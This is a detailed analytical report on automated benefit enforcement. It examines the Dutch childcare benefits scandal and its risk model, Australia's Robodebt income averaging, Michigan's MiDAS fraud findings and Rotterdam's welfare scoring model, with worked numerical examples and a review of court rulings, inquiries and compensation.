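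The tax administration refused a personal plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from intent or gross negligence. The family could still pay in instalments, but only by repaying the whole debt in 24 equal monthly payments (€400 a month for the invented family). If they fell behind, the tax administration could seize their car or force the sale of their home. The "intent or gross negligence" label generally also removed the time limit on collection, and people could lose access to debt counselling because of it.

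In February 2016, an internal memo proposed applying this label by default, without investigation, to every parent who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit. The purpose was to clear 7,000 requests for personal plans quickly. Parliament received the memo only after the inquiry's last public hearing, and the committee could not establish what had become of the proposal, so it is unclear whether staff ever applied the €3,000 threshold. However, the benefits agency's own study of how it treated selected claims, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), mentions periods in which any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label.

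A threshold like this compounds the effect of the all-or-nothing rule, which turned what would have been a proportionate debt of €96 into one of €9,600, far above €3,000. A small gap in a family's receipts could therefore lead officials to judge the family dishonest without anyone having looked at their intentions. Dienst Toeslagen suggests the threshold may be a reason why officials applied the label much more often to childcare claims than to housing claims.

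Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a random sample and found the label unjustified by current criteria in 94% of cases. Those criteria also count a label as unjustified if officials failed to record their reasons or tell the parents, so fewer than 94% may have been innocent. The result still means that the agency could seldom show why it had treated someone as a deliberate or reckless debtor.

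### How the courts confirmed the strict reading

The statute did not require an all-or-nothing approach to the benefit. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills and is the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet declined, in effect because the agency had to work mechanically and exceptions would slow it down. In 2009 Toeslagen asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut the benefit to zero when parents had not paid their contribution. The lawyer saw room for a partial benefit and advised judging each case on its merits, but called the strict reading "arguable". Toeslagen chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraud, and defended that reading in court.

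According to Professor Zijlstra's survey of the case law, appended to the inquiry's report, the Council of State held in a housing benefit case in August 2011 that the law gave the agency no power to waive or reduce a repayment. In December 2012 it upheld full recovery from parents who had not proved that they had paid all their childcare costs. Frans Weekers, then junior finance minister, had wanted to ask parents only for the missing contributions. He gave way when his officials told him that the ruling left no legal alternative.

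The most explicit ruling came in June 2016. General administrative law requires agencies to weigh a decision's harm against its purpose, but only where a statute leaves them room to do so. The Council of State decided that the benefit statutes left none, so Toeslagen could not consider the costs a parent had demonstrably paid, as the agency had argued at the hearing. The court had relied on a reading of the law that Toeslagen itself chose in 2009, and Toeslagen now relied on the court's ruling as the basis for its lack of discretion.

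The court allowed a few exceptions. In 2017 it decided that Toeslagen could not demand proof of a full year's payments if it had unlawfully stopped the benefit partway through the year and the parent had then stopped paying the provider. In April 2019 it ruled in favour of the parent with the unproven €115.44.

On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the strict reading. The statute made the benefit depend on the costs of childcare, and the court now read this to mean that a parent who had paid part of the costs could be entitled to part of the benefit. It also held that Toeslagen had to ensure that the consequences of its decisions were not disproportionate. The government introduced proportionate benefits by decree that December. The provisions had always allowed this reading, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's claim that it had no choice.

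The tax administration had tried to soften the rule in late 2014, when it proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Staff at the social affairs ministry did not want the change, and neither minister pursued it. An explicit rule is easy to find and amend, but here one ministry applied the rule and another, social affairs, was responsible for the childcare policy behind it.

### The case for a harsh penalty

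Toeslagen told the Council of State in 2019 that the strict rule deterred people from overstating their costs. If parents who were caught lost only the excess, they could gamble on not being checked. This is a serious argument. Suppose the invented family exaggerates its costs to gain an extra €1,000, and the chance of a check is *p*. If a check merely removes the excess, the expected gain is (1 − *p*) × €1,000, which is positive unless a check is certain. Under all or nothing it is

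(1 − *p*) × €1,000 − *p* × €9,600,

which is negative once the chance of a check exceeds about 9.4%.

However, a parent who loses a receipt faces the same loss of €9,600 despite having had nothing to gain. A fine for proven exaggeration could deter cheats just as well without penalising that parent. Toeslagen could already impose fines, and did so after 136 of the roughly 26,000 childcare claims that the model selected.

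Toeslagen also objected that any tolerance, such as accepting claims with 95% of the costs proved, would be arbitrary and that parents would adjust their behaviour to it. That is a fair objection to a cut-off, but a proportionate benefit has no threshold to exploit.

### The agency's study of selected claims

In December 2024, Dienst Toeslagen published its study of whether people selected by the model had been treated more harshly than others. The study built on an earlier count of the nearly 93,000 selected applications, 60 to 70% of which had ended in a reduced or stopped benefit. The selections led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. Of the more than 80,000 people involved, about 5,500 had also been officially recognised as victims of the childcare scandal.

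Only about 4% of selections led to an objection, which is weak evidence that the other decisions were sound. In the study's sample of 600 model-selected childcare files, 67 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded at least in part.

The sample contained 2,400 files, half of them selected by the model. For each benefit, the researchers drew 100 model-selected files from each of six groups: benefit stopped, cut by more than the average, cut by less, unchanged, raised, and applicants recognised as victims. They drew comparison files in the same way. The childcare comparison files came from the hand-written "high benefit, high risk" rule, and the housing ones came from people whom an official had flagged after an earlier check so that their later changes would be handled manually.

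The childcare results were as follows.

| | Selected by the model | Selected by the hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Official asked for information by letter | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Reminder sent to these people | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Official telephoned the applicant or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Later changes marked for manual handling | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
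| Entry in the fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Recognised as a victim (without the group chosen for this) | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

Dienst Toeslagen concluded that people selected by the model showed no sign of harsher treatment afterwards, and that where the groups differed, the model's group often fared better. It did find more markings for manual handling in the model's group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A marking meant that officials would automatically examine the person's next application or change as well. The practical effect seems to have been small, since officials asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases.

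### What the comparison can show

The law required reminder letters as a safeguard. Toeslagen had to ask for missing information, send a reminder if the reply was absent or incomplete, and stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In some work processes, it stopped the benefit in the reminder letter itself. In the model's group, officials sent reminders to 71 of the 221 people who had not fully replied, leaving about two-thirds without one. The rate was lower still in the other group, at 14 of 197.

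Splitting the files by outcome makes the model-selected group's advantage in reminders look even smaller. Among model-selected families whose childcare benefit Toeslagen stopped, 88 had not fully replied, and only 6 of them got a reminder. In the comparison group, 6 of 53 such families got one. The model-selected group did better only among the other families, with 65 reminders for 133 people against 8 for 144. Reminders may have produced this pattern, because a parent who responds to one can avoid losing the benefit. If so, the missing reminders mattered a great deal, but the figures cannot prove this because the researchers grouped the files by outcome.

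This sampling also limits the main conclusion. The researchers took equal numbers of stopped, reduced and unchanged claims from both sources, so the study cannot show whether officials stopped model-selected claims more often than claims from the other source. It compares the steps officials took in files with similar outcomes.

Dienst Toeslagen acknowledges that the housing comparison group was unsuitable. Officials requested information in only 12 of those 600 files. They usually made no request because they had checked the same person shortly before. The study suggests that the childcare comparison could also serve for housing because the model's results for the two benefits looked alike, but that similarity does not show how officials treated housing claims the model had not picked. The unsuitable group also inflates one of the headline differences. Officials telephoned someone in 140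 of the 1,200 model-selected files and 83 of the 1,200 others, and two-thirds of that difference comes from housing.

Agency staff who had never handled model-selected claims read and coded the files. They were told to record what their colleagues had done without judging it. That left less room for favourable interpretation, but meant that nobody asked whether a particular decision was right. Two outside professors supervised the work and endorsed the report. They added that officials might have been needlessly harsh in all the groups, and recommended research into what harshness consists of and what causes it.

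The study did not compare labels of intent or gross negligence, because they were not visible in the files that the staff read. It therefore provides little evidence about the consequence most likely to ruin a family. It supports fairly well the narrower claim that officials treated childcare claims in much the same way whether a learned model or a hand-written rule had selected them. Both groups faced the same all-or-nothing rule, and almost the same share of each later gained recognition as victims.

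### Exposure to the rules and the damage they did

The first parliamentary inquiry, by the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee, blamed the legislature for inflexible laws, the agency for the way it applied them and the courts for failing to protect individuals. It concluded that parents "never had a chance". It did not investigate risk profiles, which were outside its remit. The second inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), in February 2024. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, it found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma.

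These findings are compatible with the agency's study. A model can select one group unfairly often even if officials then treat everyone it selects the same way. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 families, and 20% of the families in each group have a €120 gap in their receipts. The model sends 6% of the first group and 2% of the second to an official, who finds every gap.

| | Families with a debt, group 1 | Families with a debt, group 2 | Debt per family | Total debt |
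|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal selection, all or nothing | 12 | 4 | €9,600 | €153,600 |
| Equal selection (4% of each), all or nothing | 8 | 8 | €9,600 | €153,600 |
| Unequal selection, proportionate benefit | 12 | 4 | €96 | €1,536 |

Equal selection removes the discrimination but still leaves 16 families with ruinous debts. If the penalty is made proportionate instead, the debts become bearable, but families in the first group are still three times as likely to be checked. The Dutch case combined discriminatory selection with disproportionate penalties, so a rule against using nationality as an input could have changed who suffered without making the penalty milder.

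Many parents came under the strict rules without a high score. When Toeslagen suspected a daycare provider of fraud, it stopped benefits for whole groups of the provider's customers before looking at them individually. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, assuming that about 80% of the parents were in the wrong. The inquiry found no figures to support this ratio. In CAF 11, the first case to draw wide attention, investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider.

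The 5,500 recognised victims whom the model had selected are also a small part of the total, which was 43,753 by the end of 2025. The 5,500 figure is almost two years older, so the overlap may have grown since. Recognition as a victim covers a person's whole history with childcare benefit, so it does not show that the model's selection caused the harm. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most victims got into trouble without being selected by the model.

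### Compensation in 2026

According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 parents had applied for compensation by 31 December 2025, and 43,301 had received at least €30,000. The average award was about €40,400. The formula includes 25% of the amount a parent wrongly lost, for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. For the invented family, these two items would come to €10,400 after eight years of problems. Adding back the lost €9,600 makes €20,000, so the minimum of €30,000 would apply. About 61% of recognised parents were awarded no more than that minimum.

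A fixed minimum is quick and spares parents from proving their losses, but it makes a mistaken recognition expensive. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The Staatssecretaris van Financiën rejected this in July. Part of the dispute is about old letters. Postal records show that Toeslagen sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent answered. The assessors also considered other factors, such as excessive demands for documents and cuts over the slightest irregularity. The ministry will not reopen the assessments, so the number of mistakes will probably remain unknown. For the same reason, the figure of 5,500 is only a rough measure of how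 many selected people the agency wronged.

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard award can claim additional damages. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so, and the ministry expected about 26,000 claims in total. It aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. One of the main routes, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that by October the government was expected to miss its target, with each year of delay costing about €200 million.

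The state may also be liable to the parents' children. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the court found the state could have foreseen the harm that years of reclaiming the benefit would do to the children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put parliamentary questions about the judgment to the government on 3 December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

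## Robodebt and Michigan: debts raised by fixed rules

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts using rules coded by people, not a learned model. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services matched tax records against the earnings that benefit recipients had declared, and the code turned the differences into debts. The Dutch scandal combined a discriminatory model with ruinous rules, which makes it hard to say how much harm each did, whereas Robodebt used only rules. Michigan's MiDAS, which accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, also applied programmed rules, and the state later counted many of its mistakes.

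### Coded rules and the advice from Data61

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, called the automation "extremely rigid" (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Once staff had coded the rules, the system applied them until somebody changed the code. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, contrast this with machine learning, which tends to behave less predictably. They argue that Robodebt's method was so simple that anyone could have foreseen the harm. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), Anton van den Hengel, who directs an Adelaide research centre, blamed ordinary human decisions and said automation had merely applied them at scale. People did make those decisions, but it does not follow that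 AI would have made better ones.

*The Robodebt Scandal* (Colquhoun, 2023) reports that the government hoped to analyse the data with artificial intelligence and consulted Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO. Data61 warned that such a method "may not be possible given the data quality". In Colquhoun's account, the scheme turned to plain automation after this advice.

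The dates contradict that order of events. CSIRO said in a written answer to the Senate that the department first approached Data61 on 27 January 2017, four months after the full launch of the online system. CSIRO's Dr Marshall told senators that Data61 had come in "after the issue, not before the issue". iTnews' *DHS hired Data61 three times to help fix its robo-debt program* reports that the three contracts were worth A$145,200 in total. The first paid for a four-day review of the existing system. The other two covered advice on a prototype for choosing whom to send into the online process, including how to build and validate "data-driven models".

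The warning about data quality therefore probably concerned a new way of selecting people, when the department was already using coded rules to raise debts. A good selection model might have spared some people a letter, but it would not have corrected the debts of those it selected, because the department would still have calculated them in the same way.

### From a reason to investigate to proof of a debt

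Human Services had compared tax and benefit data for years before Robodebt. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, usually as one figure for the year, and the department compared this with the earnings the person had declared each fortnight. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not resolve the mismatch, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information.

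At this stage, the mismatch determined which cases were selected, and the officer made inquiries to check them before any debt arose. Robodebt kept the mismatch but dropped most of the inquiries. In the online version, launched in full in September 2016, a case went through five steps.

1. The system compared the employer's figure for the year with what the recipient had declared.
2. The department sent a letter directing the recipient to explain the difference online.
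3. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread the pay evenly over the fortnights of the period that the employer had stated. This was often the whole year.
4. If the averaged pay in a fortnight exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system treated the excess as undeclared income and calculated an overpayment.
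5. The department added up the overpayments, generally with a 10% penalty, and began recovery. It could deduct money from current benefits, take tax refunds or send in debt collectors.

The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, and the government later added five more years. The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files it had once reviewed in a year. It expected to find a great deal of money in the old, unexamined mismatches. The commission pointed out that a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, and that the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money. So the department extended its checks to files that were less likely to contain a serious overpayment, while weakening the test applied to each file.

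### What averaging does to a year's wages

The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn little. An annual total cannot show when the person earned the money.

In an invented example, a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops working and claims the benefit for the other 13. She correctly declares no income while on the benefit. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and the system divides this by 26.

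A$13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight

Her benefit should supposedly have been lower by

0.5 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$175 a fortnight

and over 13 fortnights on benefit this makes a debt of

13 × A$175 = A$2,275.

With the 10% penalty, the department would demand A$2,502.50 from someone who owes nothing. If the employer had stated the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread the wages over the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to report the tax year.

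The student's case closely resembles that of Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit forced the government to concede that such debts were unlawful. Amato told the royal commission, in testimony quoted by The Conversation, that she had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then claimed a student benefit.

Averaging can also give the right answer, or miss a real debt.

| Invented recipient | Real overpayment | Overpayment after averaging |
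|---|---|---|
| Earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then claims benefit for 13 with no income | A$0 | A$2,275 |
| On benefit all year, earns a steady A$500 a fortnight and declares none of it | A$4,550 | A$4,550 |
| On benefit all year, earns A$1,000 in each of three fortnights and declares none of it | A$1,275 | A$0 |

The rule misses the third recipient's debt because A$3,000 spread over the year's 26 fortnights is about A$115 a fortnight, which is below the A$150 threshold. The amount it calculates is correct when pay is steady but can be too high or too low when pay varies. The rule therefore does not simply accept some false debts in exchange for detecting more real ones.

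Even people with steady pay could receive a false debt. The commission found that the system sometimes failed to recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same employer, and counted the wages twice. If someone in the invented scheme earns and declares A$200 a fortnight all year, double counting raises this to A$400 and produces a debt of 26 × A$100, or A$2,600. A programmer could have fixed this fault without changing the averaging rule, but fixing the averaging required information about when people had worked.

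### How rarely the assumption held

How well averaging works depends on how many recipients have steady pay. Whiteford, who analysed government data for the royal commission, reported in The Conversation that very few did. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the tax year. The share was about 5% for unemployment and student benefits, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of the others had periods in which their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

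Many people were also on a benefit for only part of the year. In 2015–16, about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and 325,000 stopped. For anyone who left benefits for a job, or lost a job and then claimed, averaging spread wages from the working months into the months on benefit. Since 1980, governments had amended the law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, the kind most likely to trigger a false debt.

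The department had evidence of the problem before it built the system. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small, and some of the averaged debts may have been too low. But a method that was wrong in nearly every case should not have been used to prove that someone owed a particular sum.

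Once the online system was running, the department defended it with a different figure. About 80% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, a term the department reasonably rejected because a letter only asked for an explanation. But the 80% didn't measure accuracy either, because averaging could create the debts that the department was counting as successes. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had a debt based on averaging. The Dutch figure for reduced benefits has the same weakness.

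### Silence as evidence

The department called averaging a "last resort", for use only when people had not supplied better information. This is the department's most reasonable defence, because some recipients had been overpaid, and dropping every case in which someone ignored a letter would give people a reason to ignore letters. Averaging was also lawful in some cases. The commission accepted that it was legitimate when other evidence showed that pay had been regular, and staff had occasionally used it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement.

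A person's failure to reply is not evidence that their pay was regular. The department could have asked employers for pay details, as it had done before, but this would have taken staff time and removed much of the planned saving.

Averaging was also unlikely to remain a last resort, because many recipients did not respond to the department. In pilots with 2,600 recipients in 2015, about 60% did not respond to its attempts to contact them. Many of the letters concerned benefits from years earlier, and the department sent them to the postal addresses or online accounts it had on file, which former recipients might no longer use. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

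The department asked those who did respond for details of earnings up to five years old, although its website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help. Other people confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it. The invented student could create a false debt by truthfully confirming that she had earned A$13,000 that year.

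Written rules are supposed to be easier to trace than a learned model, but the department gave up that advantage by sending debt notices that did not explain the calculation. Anyone with a calculator could have worked through the formula, but the recipients didn't know what it was.

Robodebt had one rule meant to protect people who might struggle with the process. Staff could put a "vulnerability indicator" on a person's file, which could entitle them to a review with help from staff. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission judged this hopelessly inadequate. The department running the scheme did not count some indicators for this purpose, such as those for people recently released from prison or with heavy caring duties. During at least part of the scheme, it offered help only if the indicator was current, and indicators could expire automatically. The rule also depended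 on someone having recorded the problem. In one case that ended in suicide, the department knew of the man's depression and suicidal thoughts but had put no indicator on his file.

### Staff returned, but averaging continued

The royal commission found that the online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts, a passage that Murray and colleagues quote to show the danger of removing people from the process. The absence of staff made things worse, because the department could send letters very quickly and nobody looked at the file of a student whose supposed income all came from the months before her claim.

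But from July 2015, before the automation was ready, staff ran a manual version of the scheme, which the commission found had dramatically increased the use of averaging. In early 2017, after a public outcry, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, introduced a manual step before any calculation by averaging, but the averaging rule stayed in place.

| Phase | Who handled a mismatch | What could establish a debt |
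|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | A compliance officer | Pay details from the recipient or employer; averaging in limited circumstances |
| Manual programme, from July 2015 | Staff | Averaged tax data, if the recipient gave no better information |
| Online system, 2016 to early 2017 | Mostly nobody | The same |
| Later versions, to November 2019 | The system, with a manual step before averaging | The same |

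In the three financial years from July 2017, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of its debt calculations. About 48% of letters led to no debt in the version that began in February 2017, up from about 20% in late 2016. The extra staff involvement may have helped people explain their earnings. But the department also changed other parts of the process and temporarily suspended averaging in many cases, so the improvement cannot be credited to staff alone.

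Human review can correct a rule only if the reviewer has better information or the authority to depart from the rule. An official who divides the same annual figure by 26 will get the same wrong debt as the computer. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed in 2015 that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. She raised her concerns with her supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

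### Legal advice and failed checks

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned in late 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that the scheme required no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income, and Cabinet approved it on that basis.

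The new law would have had to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them. The commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. Leaving averaging out of the proposal avoided that debate, so the scheme lacked legislative approval, one of the chief merits of a written rule.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice. It had just obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, officials falsely said that Human Services had since changed the proposal to meet the legal concerns.

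In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems, but concluded that the system produced accurate debts "based on the available information" and accepted that its business rules reflected the law. Debts can follow correctly from the available information and still be wrong if that information does not show when someone earned the money. The inquiry clearly gave false assurance, because it left averaging in place and ministers then answered critics by citing the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

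On 8 March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, ruled in one case that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It carried out the tribunal's instructions in each case but kept using averaging to raise other debts. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn about them.

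In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, also concluded in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, but Social Services never had the opinion finalised. When a recipient, Masterton, took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Amato's case followed. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady pay. The government then settled with Amato and agreed to a court declaration. According to iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective algorithm*, Justice Jennifer Davies held that officials had no adequate basis for concluding that Amato owed the sum claimed.

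On 19 November 2019, more than two and a half years after the tribunal's ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged tax data.

### Refunds, settlements and corruption findings

According to *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), the department sent letters to more than a million current and former recipients and raised debts against 433,000 people. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. These debts were based wholly or partly on averaging, so the number of refunds does not show how many people had owed nothing. Some would have owed a smaller sum if staff had used their real fortnightly earnings.

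The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts under the scheme. It knew of a third death that appeared to result from one of the letters, and was confident there had been others.

The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million. Clarke and colleagues put the net cost at about A$3 billion, evidently using a much broader definition.

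Recipients began a class action on the day the government announced that it would stop using averaging as the sole proof of a debt. The government settled the case in November 2020, on the day set for trial. A second settlement followed an appeal. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the law firm Gordon Legal expects to start paying compensation under the second settlement before the end of 2026. The government has promised legislation to exempt the payments from tax and prevent them from reducing anyone's current benefits.

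The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

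The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key statements from its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. For the other four, it examined only whether their conduct met the statutory definition of corruption, so its conclusions about them do not clear the scheme. The royal commission had criticised several of the four on broader grounds. It found, for example, that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared from the proposal.

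### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan introduced its Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The state's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). Officials told Michigan Public (2015) that the system saved money, made claims simpler to handle and uncovered fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, objected that it had replaced the human adjudicators.

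FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that Michigan's technology department described the state's $47 million unemployment insurance system as designed to run "without human intervention". The state's Auditor General found that the system had approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approvals. This led to unfounded charges of fraud and demands that claimants repay money the agency had approved.

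Claimants who later sued said that MiDAS searched for discrepancies between a claim and other records, such as wage reports, and sent the claimant a questionnaire. They said the system could automatically issue a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply in time or gave an answer that the programmed rules classed as unsatisfactory. Failure to reply was also grounds for a debt under Robodebt, but under the Michigan rule it was grounds for finding dishonesty. The agency could therefore record fraud against someone who had moved house and never seen the questionnaire.

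According to the claimants, some of the discrepancies came from income spreading, the system's version of averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but unemployment benefits depended on weekly earnings. A worker might earn $1,300 a week for six weeks, lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer would report $7,800. The system would spread this over all 13 weeks, at $600 a week, so she would seem to have hidden $600 in each of the seven weeks for which she truthfully reported no wages.

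Spreading wages over a quarter rather than a year moves them by weeks instead of months. That reduces the error for some people, but the method was still prone to fail when a worker lost a job mid-quarter, which is an ordinary situation for people applying for unemployment benefit.

MiDAS also processed old claims, some from as far back as 2007. A consulting report from September 2014, quoted by Government Technology, found that these claims made up 33% of the agency's workload and were harder to handle, partly because staff had to work with data converted from earlier systems. Claimants faced questions about events they might barely remember, as people did under Robodebt.

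The state changed its policy in 2015, after nearly two years of automatic findings. Claimants sued in both state and federal courts. The University of Michigan's Ford School noted in 2024 that claimants covered by one settlement had waited almost nine years for it. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency called the technology antiquated and announced plans to replace it (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

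### Error rates with and without staff

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by the computer alone. It concluded that 93% of them, almost 21,000 accusations, were wrong, according to a Guardian article carried by the AI Incident Database. The 93% covers only the automatic findings in this review, though later accounts sometimes apply it to every fraud finding from those years.

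The figure also concerns fraud, not whether the claimant owed anything. A person who was overpaid through an honest mistake may be falsely accused of fraud but still owe part of the debt. The Dutch label of intent or gross negligence raised the same issue.

The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more findings in which staff had played some part. Government Technology reported that the error rate in this group was lower but still significant. This fits the view that human review prevents some mistakes. It also suggests that involving staff did not fix all of the agency's problems, since they were still working with the discrepancies the system gave them.

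The comparison does not isolate the effect of staff review, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. Staff may have received more cases with better evidence or with claimants who had replied. For example, if they had received only accusations with stronger evidence, of which 60% were wrong, and approved every one, their group's error rate would have been 60% rather than 93%, even though they had corrected nothing.

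The figures could also understate what staff achieved. The reviews covered cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so they would not include accusations that officials had already dismissed. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, 930 of them wrongly. If officials dismiss 800 of the wrong flags and approve the rest, 200 findings remain, of which 130 are wrong. The error rate is still 65%, but the number of people wrongly found to have committed fraud has fallen by 86%.

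"Some human involvement" is also vague. It could mean that an official read the whole file and spoke to the claimant, or only that someone handled one step before the computer issued its finding. To measure the effect of human review, Michigan would have had to send a random share of flagged cases to staff, define what they were to examine, and count both the accusations they dismissed and those they upheld.

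## Amsterdam welfare and Dutch student grants: leaving sensitive data out

The Dutch benefits agency let its childcare model use citizenship for years, so an obvious remedy is an input rule that excludes such data. Three other Dutch bodies had such a rule. Rotterdam and Amsterdam each used a learned model to pick welfare cases for investigation, and the student finance agency DUO used a hand-written profile to pick students for home visits. All three still disproportionately selected people with a migration background at some stage, and measuring this required the data that the rule excluded.

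### Rotterdam's language variables

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it ranked them with a model originally built by the consultancy Accenture and investigated people from the top of the list, about 1,000 a year on average. The model had 315 inputs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, says these included age and sex but not race, ethnicity or place of birth.

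Twenty of the inputs concerned a person's command of Dutch. Welfare recipients have to speak Dutch or show that they are trying to learn it, so the city had a reason to hold this information. But the information is also a proxy for origin, like the age of a citizen number in the childcare model. People who had not met the language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group as those who had. After an outside audit, the city removed some proxies but left others in.

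Braun, Constantaras and colleagues tested the model in two ways in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and compared each person's two scores. The second test isolates the effect of a single input, but nobody can run it for ethnicity, because the model has no ethnicity field to change. When a rule keeps a trait out of the model's inputs, only the first kind of test is possible for that trait, and it requires knowing who belongs to which group.

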